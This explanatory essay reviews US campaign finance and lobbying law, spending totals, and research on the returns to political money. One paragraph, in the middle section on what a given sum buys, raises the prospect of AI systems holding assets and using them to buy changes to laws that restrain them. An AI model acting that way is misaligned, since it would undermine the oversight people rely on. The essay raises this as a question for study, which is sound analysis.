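# Converting wealth into political power: the evidence from lobbying and campaign finance

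## How money lawfully enters politics

Political finance is the money that people and organisations spend to influence who holds public office and what office-holders decide. In the United States, two bodies of law govern most of it. Campaign finance law covers donations to candidates, parties and committees, and election spending on advertising and turnout. Lobbying law covers paid contact with lawmakers or officials to influence a decision, and mostly requires disclosure. Bribery, an agreed exchange of money for an official act, is a crime under separate law.

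Political scientists and economists have argued for decades about how much lawful spending helps rich people and firms get the laws they want. Some regard it as one of the best investments a company can make, while others doubt that it buys much. They disagree partly because "money in politics" covers several routes, which differ in their limits and in what the spender gets.

### Money in elections

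The most tightly regulated route is the contribution, a gift to a candidate, party or committee. Under federal caps for the 2025–26 cycle, an individual may give up to $3,500 per election to a candidate and $5,000 a year to an ordinary political action committee (PAC), which pools donations to support or oppose candidates, according to Mint's *US midterms 2026* (2026). Primaries and general elections count separately, so a married couple can give one Senate candidate up to $14,000. Corporations may not give to federal candidates from their own funds, but they may sponsor a PAC that collects from executives and shareholders. For 2023–24, 1,677 corporate PACs filed reports, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Statistical Summary of 24-Month Campaign Activity of the 2023-2024 Election Cycle* (2025). All PACs together gave federal candidates $452.8 million in those two years.

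In Buckley v. Valeo (1976), the Supreme Court held that Congress may limit what a person gives to a candidate, but not what a candidate, a campaign or an independent supporter spends. The justices reasoned that a large gift could be part of a corrupt bargain with the candidate. They thought an advertisement bought without consulting the candidate carried much less of that danger, and that limiting it would restrict speech.

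Courts then extended this reasoning in steps. First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti (1978) lets corporations spend on ballot measure campaigns, where voters decide a proposed law directly and there is no candidate to corrupt. Citizens United v. FEC (2010) lets corporations and unions pay for independent election spending from their general treasuries. Two months later, a federal appeals court held in SpeechNow.org v. FEC (2010) that groups that only spend independently may accept gifts of any size, since if the spending does not corrupt, neither do the gifts that pay for it. These rulings assume that money given to a candidate can buy favours and that money spent independently of a candidate mostly cannot. The justices reached that assumption largely by argument, and it may or may not be true.

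SpeechNow led to the super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, used this route in the 2026 Texas Senate race, where he could have given at most $7,000 directly to the campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate. According to Mint, Musk gave $158 million in September to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, which passed the same amount to Texas PAC, which supported Paxton.

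Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can be a non-profit organisation that does not have to name its own. Reporters call this undisclosed money "dark money". Adevărul's *Miliardarii care finanțează alegerile intermediare din SUA din 2026. Topul donatorilor* (2026), a Romanian summary of an Al Jazeera analysis, lists One Nation and Majority Forward among the large contributors that do not have to disclose their donors. Capital's *Проміжні вибори до Конгресу США можуть стати найдорожчими в історії країни* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same analysis, reports $133 million from One Nation, which leans Republican, and $102 million from Majority Forward, which leans Democratic. OpenSecrets, a research organisation that tracks money in American politics, expects undisclosed money to pass $1.5 billion in the 2026 midterms, compared with a record $1.35 billion in 2024, according to Outlook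 India's *US Midterms* (2026).

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who campaigns for tighter rules, told Al Jazeera that dark money is hidden only from voters, and that politicians know where it comes from. If he is right, officials can still feel indebted to donors, and secrecy only prevents others from checking. His claim is about private conversations, so filings cannot show whether it is true.

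Finally, candidates may spend unlimited amounts of their own money on their campaigns. In Buckley, the Supreme Court struck down the cap on this spending, partly because candidates who fund their own campaigns depend less on outside donors. Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, spent about $1 billion of his own money on a losing bid for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination.

### Lobbying, ballot measures and lawsuits

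The law does not cap spending on lobbying. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires lobbying firms to file a quarterly report for each client, naming the lobbyists, the issues, the agencies or houses of Congress they contacted and the fee, as Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* (2026) explains. Companies with lobbyists on staff file similar reports. But a person counts as a lobbyist for a client only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying, so much strategic advice and many chief executives' phone calls go unreported.

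Clients often pay lobbyists for their connections to officials. Ballard Partners, the firm of a leading Trump fundraiser, took in over $88.1 million in lobbying revenue in 2025, nearly four times its total for the year before, according to Sludge's *K Street's Trump Boom* (2026). The firm had formerly employed Pam Bondi, who became President Trump's attorney general, and Susie Wiles, who became his White House chief of staff. More than 200 new clients paid it roughly $55.6 million, an average of less than $280,000 each. That average is a rough price for well-connected representation and doesn't show what the clients got. Sludge found that most of the highest-paying new clients were foreign companies or had significant foreign interests. Foreign nationals may not give or spend money in American elections, but they can hire lobbyists.

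In about half the states, citizens can petition to put a proposed law to a popular vote, bypassing the legislature. Spending on these ballot measure campaigns has no cap. The federal government has no equivalent process. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app companies spent roughly $200 million backing Proposition 22, a 2020 California measure that classified their drivers as independent contractors, and voters passed it.

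Litigation can change a rule without a vote. SpeechNow.org was a small association that wanted to accept gifts above the $5,000 cap to pay for independent advertising. It sued the election commission with the help of lawyers from two donor-funded advocacy organisations, and its victory allowed other groups to do the same. In such a case, donors can lawfully pay for legal work, finding a suitable plaintiff and years of appeals, but they cannot pay the judge.

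### How much money there is

Spending on federal lobbying reached about $5.3 billion in 2025, the latest full year, according to Bloomberg Government's count from disclosure filings. OpenSecrets' total also passed $5 billion for the first time, and both counts showed the largest annual rise since quarterly disclosure began, as The Hilltop (2026), a student newspaper, reports. OpenSecrets had counted $4.4 billion for 2024, according to Washington Examiner's *Federal lobbying hit record $4.4 billion in 2024* (2025). Bloomberg Government found that filings on trade rose by 42 per cent in 2025 and filings on taxation by 20 per cent. This suggests that companies were responding to a government that had opened tariffs and tax rules to change, so the higher total does not necessarily mean that lobbying became more effective.

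Several incompatible counts of election spending circulate. PBS's *The cost of this election* (2024) reported on election night an OpenSecrets estimate of $15.9 billion for the 2024 federal cycle, including $5.5 billion for the presidential race. The Federal Election Commission later reported that presidential candidates spent $1.8 billion and congressional candidates $3.7 billion. Independent expenditures, meaning election spending that is not coordinated with a candidate, came to $4.4 billion, nearly ten times what PACs gave directly to candidates. Super PACs accounted for $2.7 billion of that. The commission also reports $15.5 billion in PAC spending, but adding this to the other figures can count the same dollar twice, because some PACs, such as the online donation processors ActBlue and WinRed, exist mainly to forward other people's gifts.

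OpenSecrets projected that spending on the 2026 midterms would reach $11.9 billion, nearly 30 per cent more than in 2022, according to Outlook India. (The same article elsewhere labels that sum as outside spending alone, which cannot be right.) By mid-October campaigns and groups had spent more than $9.5 billion, including about $5.5 billion by PACs and super PACs, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk leads US midterm election donations with nearly $500 million* (2026). The projection predates the vote on 3 November, and final figures are probably months away, since the commission published its 2023–24 summary in April 2025.

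An advertising executive told Marketplace, in *Midterm election spending could be the most expensive in history* (2026), that the 2026 midterms would be the first to cost more than the presidential cycle before them. That looks right for advertising. Mint reports that the tracking firm AdImpact forecast $11.6 billion for 2026, while Campaigns & Elections' *2026 Will Be the Most Expensive Cycle Ever, New Estimates Show* gives $11.2 billion for 2024. But AdImpact includes state races, and by OpenSecrets' count of federal spending, the 2026 midterms fall about $4 billion short of 2024.

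Most of the growth has come through the uncapped routes. House and Senate candidates had raised around $3.56 billion, according to data downloaded on 5 November for USAFacts' *How much money are candidates raising for the 2026 midterm?* (2026). The commission's full-cycle figures were $3.76 billion for 2022 and $4.0 billion for 2020. Late reports will raise the 2026 figure somewhat, but candidate fundraising has levelled off while the overall total has risen sharply.

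A few donors supply much of the rest. The 40 largest had given $2.4 billion by 14 October, equal to about a quarter of all spending by then, according to a Brennan Center count reported by Hindustan Times. In the summary of *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors* (Brunet, 2026), the centre, which favours stricter limits, says that since Citizens United this group has given more, leaned further towards Republicans and become less transparent, and that cryptocurrency has surged in it while organised labour has dropped out. Corporations matter less than the fame of Citizens United might suggest. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants the ruling overturned, counted $461 million in corporate spending for the 2024 cycle in *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), and $737 million so far for 2026 in *Corporations Pour Record-Smashing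 $737 Million Into 2026 Midterms* (2026). Musk alone gave $446 million by Al Jazeera's figures, and nearly $500 million by the BBC's.

### What a given sum obtains

Large totals show that people spend money on politics, but they are very little evidence of what people get for it. Measuring that requires the conversion rate, which is how much political result a given sum of money obtains. The rate depends heavily on which result we measure, and there are at least four possibilities.

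Access is a chance to be heard by a decision-maker, such as in a meeting with a senator or her staff. A legislator's vote is a decision on a bill or an amendment, on the floor or in committee. An election result is a seat won or lost. A change in the rules is a new statute, regulation or court ruling, though for many spenders the valuable outcome is preventing one.

Evidence that money affects one political outcome does not show that it affects another. If an experiment establishes that donors get more meetings, a senator may still listen politely and vote as she would have anyway. Even if money does change her vote, one vote in a chamber of 100 changes a statute only when the margin is that thin, and the House and the president have to agree as well. A super PAC may get its candidate elected, but he may then vote as any other member of his party would, which gives the donor a party majority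 but no provision written for him. Similarly, even if advertising has almost no effect on Senate races, where both sides already spend hundreds of millions of dollars, a lobbyist may still be able to get three lines into a tax bill that no voter will read. Much of the disagreement between people who think money buys everything and people who think it buys nothing arises because they have studied different outcomes.

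The other complication is that the conversion rate can differ between the first dollar and the last. In an invented example, an unknown candidate has a 10 per cent chance of winning. Her first $10 million introduces her to voters and raises her chance to 30 per cent, the second $10 million raises it to 38 and the third to 40. On average, each million adds one percentage point. But the last $10 million adds only two points in all, so its marginal return, the extra result from extra money, is a fifth of the average. Using the average to forecast the effect of another $30 million would greatly overstate it.

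Spending by opponents can also hide the effect of money. If a rival matches every dollar, the race may end where it began, and a researcher who compares totals with outcomes will find no effect, even though either side would have lost ground by stopping. In other cases, early money does nothing and a later dollar does a lot. A ballot measure campaign, for example, has to pay people to gather signatures, and if it falls short of the required number, it has no chance of passing a law. The Tullock puzzle, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, is why firms spend so little on politics when so much is at stake. The answer depends partly on this difference between average and marginal returns.

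People who work on AI safety have recently begun to ask the same question about AI systems. Some writers propose that these systems should be able to hold property, as companies do. If a system controlled assets for its own ends, it would matter what those assets could buy, including whether they could buy changes to the laws meant to restrain it. This is separate from the political spending of AI companies, whose money belongs to human shareholders. That spending is already considerable, with lobbyists receiving almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. What an AI system could buy would depend on which routes the law left open to it and on marginal returns at sums larger than anyone has yet spent, where the evidence is thinnest.

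## The view that lobbying is a high-return investment

On this view, lobbying is an investment, and companies do it because they expect to get back more than they spend. One line in a tax bill can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a single company, while the new clients of Ballard Partners paid the firm less than $280,000 each on average in 2025. At that price, lobbying can be worthwhile even if it rarely succeeds. If it raises the chance of a $100 million tariff exemption by one percentage point, the client's expected benefit is $1 million, more than three times what it paid.

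Both supporters and critics of corporate political spending hold this view. Sonecon's *Corporate Political Spending* (2012) defends the practice, partly by arguing that shareholders profit from it. Stephen Mazza, a law professor at the University of Kansas, also thinks the returns are real but finds them troubling. Both sides rely on a fairly small set of estimates, which differ greatly in what they count as a return.

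### The 2004 tax holiday

The best-known estimate, a return of 22,000 per cent, concerns a tax break in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004. The United States then taxed its companies at 35 per cent on profits earned anywhere in the world, but generally only once they brought the money home, so many left it abroad. The Act gave them one chance to bring these profits back and pay tax on only 15 per cent of them, an effective rate of 5.25 per cent. In response, 843 firms brought home over $312 billion, according to a University of Kansas press release, *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009).

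Researchers can rarely measure what a change in the law is worth to companies, but the tax cut on repatriated profits lasted a single tax year, and companies disclosed in audited accounts how much they had repatriated. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, compared those disclosures with lobbying records. According to their introduction, reprinted in the blog post *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009), 93 of the 476 firms with usable figures had lobbied for the lower rate. Those 93 repatriated $208 billion, saved $62.5 billion in tax and spent $282.7 million on lobbying. They saved about $221 for each dollar spent, which is the source of the "$220 for every dollar" reported in the press. Eli Lilly, a drug maker, spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, a slightly better ratio.

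The saving in this calculation is the difference between the tax firms paid and the tax they would have owed on the same money at 35 per cent. Without the holiday, though, most firms would probably have left much of the money abroad and owed nothing on it for years. Their real gain was the value of having the cash at home, less the 5.25 per cent tax, and that was probably a good deal smaller than $62.5 billion. It was still large enough that several firms borrowed money to repatriate it.

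The tax holiday is also an unusual case, and the lobbying for it succeeded. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor (*Why do firms lobby?*, 2009) that nobody knows whether such a return is normal, because the direct benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to estimate. Popular accounts tend to omit this caveat. A 2012 KALW radio story, for example, used the tax holiday to answer the general question of what a corporation gets back from a good lobbyist.

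Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, studied the same tax break with a more careful method. They took 511 American multinationals that had PACs and at least five years of history, and measured how much each firm's political spending rose in 2003–04, when Congress was writing the Act, compared with the previous two years. To isolate the part of the increase that was related to the tax holiday, they used the ideology of the member of Congress to whom each firm had previously given most. A firm with a conservative ally should need to spend less to win a tax cut that the ally already wants, and the ally's ideology should not otherwise affect how much money the firm repatriates.

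For the median firm, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with $32.35 million in tax savings, and an extra $100,000 in PAC contributions with $15.64 million. The lobbying figure is about a seventh of the Kansas estimate, but few ordinary investments return $32 on the dollar. Chen and colleagues regard their estimates as upper bounds, partly because earlier spending on the same cause may have contributed to the savings.

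### Tax rates

A single tax holiday may be a poor guide to lobbying in an ordinary year. Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009), in *Lobbying and Taxes*, looked at all US firms with public financial statements and found that those that lobbied more in one year had a lower effective tax rate (tax as a share of profit) in the next. For the average firm that lobbies, 1 per cent more lobbying went with an effective rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower.

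These numbers imply enormous returns. A hypothetical company with $1 billion in profit and a $1 million lobbying budget would cut its tax bill by at least $5 million if it spent another $10,000, a return of $500 per dollar. The relationship cannot hold for large increases in spending, because doubling the budget would wipe out more than the whole 35 per cent rate. At most it describes small differences between firms that already lobby, and even there $500 per dollar is hard to believe, since any finance director who noticed such a return would immediately spend more. The direction of the result is more credible than its size. In Business' *Campaign Contribs Correlate to Paying Lower Tax Rates* reports that Brown, Drake and Wellman found something similar for contributions. Companies that gave to members of the two tax-writing committees in Congress had lower and steadier effective tax rates.

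Some published estimates of the return on lobbying include only companies chosen for their good outcomes. The Sunlight Foundation's *Lobbying and declining corporate tax burdens* (2013), produced by a group that campaigned for open government, selected seven companies whose tax rates had fallen between 2007 and 2010. At their old rates the seven would have paid $11 billion more, a return of 2,069 per cent if lobbying caused the entire fall. The researchers acknowledged that condition, but they left out companies that lobbied on taxes and whose rates stayed the same or rose.

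### Universities and earmarks

Universities offer a cleaner test of the return on lobbying than companies do. Most are non-profits that may not make PAC contributions, so lobbying is almost their only way to influence Congress. Many of the gains can also be measured through earmarks, which are lines in spending bills that give money to named projects without the expert review that other research grants go through. Each earmark has a dollar value and a known recipient. By 2001 Congress was earmarking nearly $1.7 billion a year for universities, up from less than $17 million in 1980.

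de Figueiredo and Silverman (2006), in *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, found that the return depended on who represented the university. Where its House member sat on the Appropriations Committee, which writes the spending bills, 10 per cent more lobbying brought 2.8 per cent more earmark money. With a senator on the Senate's equivalent committee, it brought 3.5 per cent more. Universities with neither got little or nothing for their lobbying, and many of the estimates for them were statistically indistinguishable from zero. In an earlier version, de Figueiredo and Silverman (2002) put the average return at $11 to $17 per dollar with a senator on the committee and $20 to $36 with a House member.

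The committee seat matters because lobbying works here mainly by helping a legislator do what she already wants to do. Committee members like to send money home because it wins votes, and they send more of it to local universities even when those universities do not lobby. A lobbyist can tell the member which project to fund in time for the yearly deadline. A legislator without a seat may be just as willing to help a local university but lacks the power to do so, and one with a seat has little reason to help a university in someone else's district. Lobbying therefore multiplies an advantage that a university gets from its location. According to a blog post on the research, *Academic rent-seeking and direct appropriations* (2005), universities' fortunes tended to rise and fall as senators from their states joined and left the committee.

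The same post also gives much lower returns of $1.56 in earmarks for each extra dollar of lobbying without a committee member, and more than $4.50 with one. Part of the gap may come from the difference between average and marginal returns. If 10 per cent more lobbying brings about 3 per cent more earmarks, an extra dollar yields about three-tenths of what the average dollar does. An average return of $11 to $36 would then mean a return of about $3 to $11 on the last dollar, which is still very good and not far from $4.50.

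### What investors will pay for political ties

Many of the benefits that companies seek never appear in a public document, so some researchers estimate their value from share prices, assuming that investors know roughly what political influence is worth. Sonecon relies on a 2010 study in The Journal of Finance by Cooper, Gulen and Ovtchinnikov, which covered 1,930 firms and 819,000 contribution records from 1979 to 2004, according to *Is Lobbying Valuable*. Firms that had supported more candidates over the previous five years earned an additional 2.6 per cent in excess returns for each standard deviation increase in the number of candidates. *Corporate Lobbying and Firm Performance* reports that portfolios of the firms with the highest lobbying intensity beat their benchmarks for three years.

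Chen and colleagues doubt that studies of this kind measure a return. Managers of companies that are doing well may simply enjoy spending money on politics, and there is no set number of years over which researchers should count the gain. High returns on shares in companies that lobby heavily could also be compensation for risk, since profits that depend on a government's favour can vanish when policy changes.

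Event studies avoid some of these problems by measuring how share prices respond to unexpected political news. In January 2006 the lobbyist Jack Abramoff pleaded guilty to bribing politicians, which put the lobbying industry under scrutiny. Borisov and colleagues (2014) found that for every additional $100,000 a firm had spent on lobbying in the previous three years, it lost about $1.2 million in market value around the plea. That suggests investors valued past lobbying at roughly $12 or more per dollar spent. But the study also found suggestive evidence that part of this value came from potentially unethical practices, so $12 may overstate what lawful lobbying was worth. *The Returns to Lobbying on Trade Policy*, a working paper on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, uses Donald Trump's unexpected victory in 2016, which doomed that trade deal. Companies that had advocated for the deal lost 1.68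 per cent of their share price. This shows that the deal mattered to them, but not how much their advocacy had contributed to it.

The most recent work treats lobbying partly as insurance. Buzard, Canen and Saiegh, in *Mitigating Policy Uncertainty*, studied roughly 2,500 listed companies before the 2020 presidential election. They used stock option prices, which rise when traders expect a share price to swing, to estimate how much election risk investors saw in each firm. Firms that lobbied had between 11.5 and 21.8 per cent less election risk, relative to the average. Lowry and Volkova (2025), in *Corporate Lobbying of Bureaucrats*, found that 80 per cent of the 500 largest firms lobbying Congress also lobby executive agencies, and that they increase this lobbying when an agency opens an investigation into them. If a company avoids a penalty this way, studies of tax bills would miss the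 gain.

These relationships also take time to build. Andrieu and Cutinelli-Rendina (2026) show in *Long-Term Political Connections and the Returns to Corporate Lobbying* that firms lobby the committees whose members they have funded, keep funding those members after they change committee, and follow them into new lobbying topics. A company, unlike a university, can therefore invest in a legislator long before it needs anything from her. Comparing one year's fees with one year's tax saving leaves out that earlier spending and overstates the return.

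### Why a shared gain inflates the return

An average return, total gain divided by total cost, is a reasonable measure of a coalition's success if its spending produced the whole gain. It is a poor guide for a company deciding whether to join, because a general tax cut reaches every qualifying firm whether it lobbied or not. In the Kansas data, 383 of the 476 firms did not lobby for the holiday. They brought home about $90 billion at the same 5.25 per cent rate, which by the same arithmetic saved them some $27 billion. The news report *Study finds billions for businesses in tax changes* put the total saving for all firms at close to $100 billion.

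The estimated return on a lobbying campaign depends on how it is calculated. Suppose that ten firms each spend $1 million on a bill that would save each of them $100 million, and the bill passes. Total savings divided by total spending is $100 per dollar. Now suppose the bill had an 80 per cent chance of passing without lobbying, and each firm's spending added two percentage points. Together the firms spent $10 million to add 20 points to the chance of saving $1 billion, an expected gain of $200 million, or $20 per dollar. Each firm's own $1 million added two points to its chance of saving $100 million, an expected gain of $2 per dollar. Karam Kang's 2016 study of energy bills estimates returns roughly as in the last two calculations, from changes in a bill's chances of passing.

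The estimate by Chen and colleagues has the same problem, because Congress gave every firm the same rate. A firm could not get a better rate by lobbying more, so a link between a firm's own lobbying and its repatriation cannot show how much the lobbying changed the law's chances of passing.

However, the coalition's $282.7 million in lobbying was only about 0.45 per cent of the $62.5 billion saved. Taking that saving at face value, the 93 firms broke even if all their lobbying together made the holiday half a percentage point more likely. This is probably the best argument for the view, because it holds even if the $220 figure is badly wrong.

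### Who organises and who pays

Most of the 476 firms got the lower rate without lobbying for it. This fits the economist Mancur Olson's argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, because each of them benefits whether or not they help. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake are the most likely to overcome this problem. In some of them, one member gains so much that it would pay the whole cost alone.

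The tax holiday fits this well. The 93 firms that lobbied made up a fifth of the sample but repatriated 70 per cent of the money, and they saved an average of about $670 million each. Pfizer alone repatriated $37 billion, and the lower rate saved it about $11 billion. A company in that position has good reason to hire lobbyists whatever the others do, and smaller firms can benefit without lobbying themselves.

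If a subsidy takes $1 from each of 100 million households and gives $20 million to each of five firms, the firms will lobby for it. Most households will never hear of it, and none will spend an afternoon opposing it to save a dollar. The tax evidence partly supports this argument. In the abstract of *Lobbying and Taxes*, Richter and colleagues conclude that individual firms gain considerably from lobbying while the cost to the government appears modest. Holders of the view infer that a lobbyist working on a narrow provision usually meets little organised resistance, so her services can be cheap relative to what she wins.

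Olson's argument also helps explain why high returns might persist. Each of the ten firms in the example above counts only its own tenth of the benefit, so it stops spending when its last dollar brings it one dollar in return. At that point, another dollar would still be worth $10 to the group. Large unexploited returns are therefore unsurprising for a broad tax cut, but harder to explain for an earmark, a contract or a company-specific exemption, where the firm that pays gets the whole benefit.

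### What the view predicts

If lobbying is an investment, firms should keep spending on it until the last dollar earns no more than it would elsewhere. The average return can still be high at that point. Buzard and colleagues build this assumption into a model in which a firm's gain from lobbying grows with its spending raised to a power of about 0.34, so doubling the budget raises the gain by only about 27 per cent. A firm that spends the right amount earns about $3 per dollar on average (one divided by 0.34) and $1 on the last dollar. The model also includes a fixed cost of about $12,500 to start lobbying, and only 32 per cent of firms in their data lobbied. However, they inferred the curve from what firms spend by assuming that firms already choose the best amount, so the curve can't be used to test whether they do.

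The university study comes closer to a test, with mixed results. Among universities that had a committee member and lobbied, de Figueiredo and Silverman could not reject the hypothesis that the last dollar spent on lobbying returned one dollar. Yet most universities with a committee member did not lobby, and so missed the returns that others were getting.

For large companies the prediction looks worse. In *The Political Power of Firms*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2025) found that combined spending on lobbying, contributions, politically motivated charity and several less visible channels averaged about 0.05 per cent of revenue for the S&P 500, an index of 500 large listed companies. People who think political money buys little emphasize how small such sums are.

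Firms sometimes stop lobbying early because they think spending more would achieve nothing. In 2011 several companies, including Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft, formed a coalition to win a second tax holiday. They spent $760,000 and gave up in March 2012, concluding that there was little political will for it that year. In 2013 Apple's chief executive told a Senate subcommittee that the company had $100 billion offshore. A holiday on the 2004 terms would have been worth about $30 billion to Apple. The first holiday came at a much better time. The World Trade Organization had ruled an American export subsidy illegal, and the European Union was imposing tariffs until Congress repealed it. Repeal would free about $50 billion, and lobbyists in 2004 were competing over how Congress would use it.

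## The view that political money buys little

If influence were as profitable as the studies of tax breaks and earmarks suggest, firms should spend far more on it than they do. This discrepancy is known as the Tullock puzzle. When Tullock raised it in 1972, American campaigns cost about $200 million. At an ordinary rate of return, donors could have earned at most $250 million to $300 million from that sum, while federal spending and regulation were worth hundreds of billions. Either donors were ignoring huge profits, or their money bought much less than most people assumed.

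Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found the same gap a generation later, and concluded that contributions buy little. They compared what people and companies in an industry gave to candidates and parties with what the government provided to that industry:

| Industry | Contributions in 2000 | Policy at stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence contractors | $13.2 million | $134 billion in procurement contracts (2000) |
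| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies (1999) |
| Crop producers and processors | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports (2000) |
| Dairy | $1.3 million | Almost $1 billion in price supports (2002 farm act) |

These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat. Defence firms have to build what they sell, so a contract is worth only the profit on it. Interest groups also spent about $3 billion on lobbying in 1997–98, ten times what they gave through PACs. But if defence firms made a 10 per cent profit and spent ten times as much on lobbying as on contributions, their profit would still be about 90 times their political spending.

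Sugar is the most extreme case. Thomas Stratmann estimated that a $3,000 contribution from a sugar PAC made a legislator almost certain to vote yes, and that without the industry's money the sugar subsidy would have lost a 1985 House vote 203 to 210 instead of winning it 267 to 146. On those estimates, $192,000 in contributions bought the industry more than $5 billion over five years.

### Who gives

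Candidates and parties raised nearly $3 billion for the 2000 elections, including nearly $2.4 billion from individuals. About 21 million people gave an average of $115 each, and almost none of them could have expected a subsidy in return. Companies, unions and associations gave about $380 million from their own treasuries. Interest groups could legally have given more, since only 4 per cent of PAC contributions to congressional candidates came near the $10,000 maximum, and 40 per cent of the 500 largest companies had no PAC.

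Giving also tracks income. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that 94 top executives of 12 large corporations gave about $51 to politics for every $100,000 they earned, nearly the same share as Americans as a whole. From 1912 to 2000, presidential campaigns cost a roughly constant fraction of GDP, and a smaller one than in the 1880s and 1890s. If donors were buying policy, campaign spending should have grown as government grew. Because income and government spending rose together nationally, Ansolabehere and colleagues tested this with elections for governor from 1976 to 2000. When a state's income per head rose by 1 per cent, campaign spending per head rose by about 1.2 per cent, while growth in the state budget had no detectable effect.

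Candidates who need more money mostly get it from individuals. In safe House seats, PACs supplied 46 per cent of campaign funds and individuals 48 per cent. In close races, the PAC share was only 31 per cent and the individual share was 60 per cent, mostly because of gifts under $500. A candidate who can raise money from individuals has little reason to change her vote for a PAC.

### Contributions and votes in Congress

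Researchers usually test whether contributions buy votes by checking whether legislators who received more from an interest group voted its way more often than others of the same party and ideology. Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 such studies. In about three-quarters of the estimates, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to reduce support for the group's position.

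*Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* (2003), a working paper, reports in its abstract that only one in four studies supports the idea that contributions buy votes. Its own table is more favorable to that idea. The table counts estimates, and 124 of 472 were significant in the expected direction, when chance alone would produce about one in 40. Thirty of the 34 studies with a full count contain at least one such estimate. Studies of many unrelated votes lower the overall share (one supplied 100 estimates, of which six were significant), while several studies of a narrow issue such as trucking, banking or farm subsidies found effects in most of their estimates.

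Many of those effects may not be real, because PACs give to legislators who already agree with them. Ansolabehere and colleagues tried to account for this using the scores that the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, gave House members from 1978 to 1994 for how often they voted its way. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most two points on a 100-point scale, and an extra $50,000 from labour PACs with a change of six points. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican moved the score by more than 30 points. When they compared each member only with the same member in other years, the effect of contributions disappeared. Scores from five other organisations gave similar results.

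This is good evidence that PACs don't change a legislator's general voting record. It is weaker evidence about a legislator who gets the same cheque and votes the same way every year, because the comparison relies on changes in giving. The Chamber also scores only 12 to 20 bills per Congress, so its scores would miss most of the obscure provisions that lobbyists work on.

Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that political giving is mainly a form of participation and consumption, like giving to charity or public radio. That seems right for someone who gives $115. They find it harder to explain why corporate PACs give at all, and why those PACs favour committee chairs and likely winners. One explanation they suggest is that the PACs earn an ordinary return, perhaps 20 per cent, on small sums. The consumption argument also doesn't extend easily to lobbying, since few companies can be hiring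 lobbyists because they enjoy taking part in politics.

### Why influence might be cheap

Low political spending could mean that money has very little influence or that influence is very cheap. Several theories explain how it could be cheap.

The most familiar explanation for low political spending is free-riding. It could explain low spending on a shared gain such as the 2004 tax holiday, but not on a gain that goes to one firm. Defence procurement is hard to explain this way, because the contracts go to particular firms, yet the industry's contributions came to about 0.01 per cent of the contracts' value.

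Competition among politicians could also keep the price down. If 60 senators are nearly indifferent to a provision and a lobbyist needs 51 votes, any senator who asks for a lot loses out to one who asks for less. Politicians who control something nobody else can supply should be able to charge more, and committee chairs and party leaders do raise substantially more than other members. Ansolabehere and colleagues object that such theories assume a single donor, and that if returns were that high, other donors would enter and bid up the price.

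*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2007) shows that a vote buyer might not have to pay at all. In an example from the working paper (Dal Bó 2004), three neighbours vote on whether to sell their shared green space to a developer for a terrible price. Suppose the sale would cost each of them $10,000. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus $10,000 if his vote is decisive. If the other two vote the same way, a neighbour can't change the result, so he may as well take the penny. If they split, his vote decides the matter, and the developer compensates him in full. Each neighbour is better off voting yes whatever the others do, so all three vote yes, no single vote is decisive, and the developer gets the land for three pennies.

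The price rises if the developer's payment for a yes vote cannot depend on how the others vote. She then has to compensate two neighbours in full, which costs $20,000. Legislators may also suffer a personal loss, such as fewer votes at the next election, when constituents see them support a bad bill. If that loss is *c* and the loss from the decision itself is *L*, the price of the committee is the smaller of 3*c* and 2(*L* + *c*). With *L* at $10,000 and *c* at $1,000, that is $3,000. A unanimity rule defeats the scheme because it makes every yes vote decisive, and parties can raise the price by holding their members to a joint position.

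Dal Bó's model therefore predicts that influence will be cheapest where one organised interest faces many legislators whose constituents are not watching. But the model is theoretical, and a donor who wants to avoid committing bribery has to rely on hints, which can't specify payments as precisely as the model assumes.

### Threats that cost nothing

In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), Chamon and Kaplan argue that donors get much of their influence from money they could spend but don't. In their model, an interest group tells a candidate that it will fund her opponent if she refuses to support its policy. If the group gives her $2,000 and threatens to give her opponent $10,000, she has as much reason to cooperate as she would for a gift of $12,000, but public records show only the $2,000.

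They apply this to the sugar industry, which contributed $2.8 million in the 1998 election cycle, when the federal sugar programme was worth about $1 billion a year to producers. Eleven of its 17 PACs had at least $10,000 in reserve, the most each could give a candidate, so together they could threaten to give $110,000 to any House member's opponent. Across 435 seats, those threats total $48 million, 40 times what the PACs gave House candidates. Two years of sugar benefits were still about 40 times larger than the $48 million. The calculation also counts the same reserves 435 times, so the threat works only if very few members defy it.

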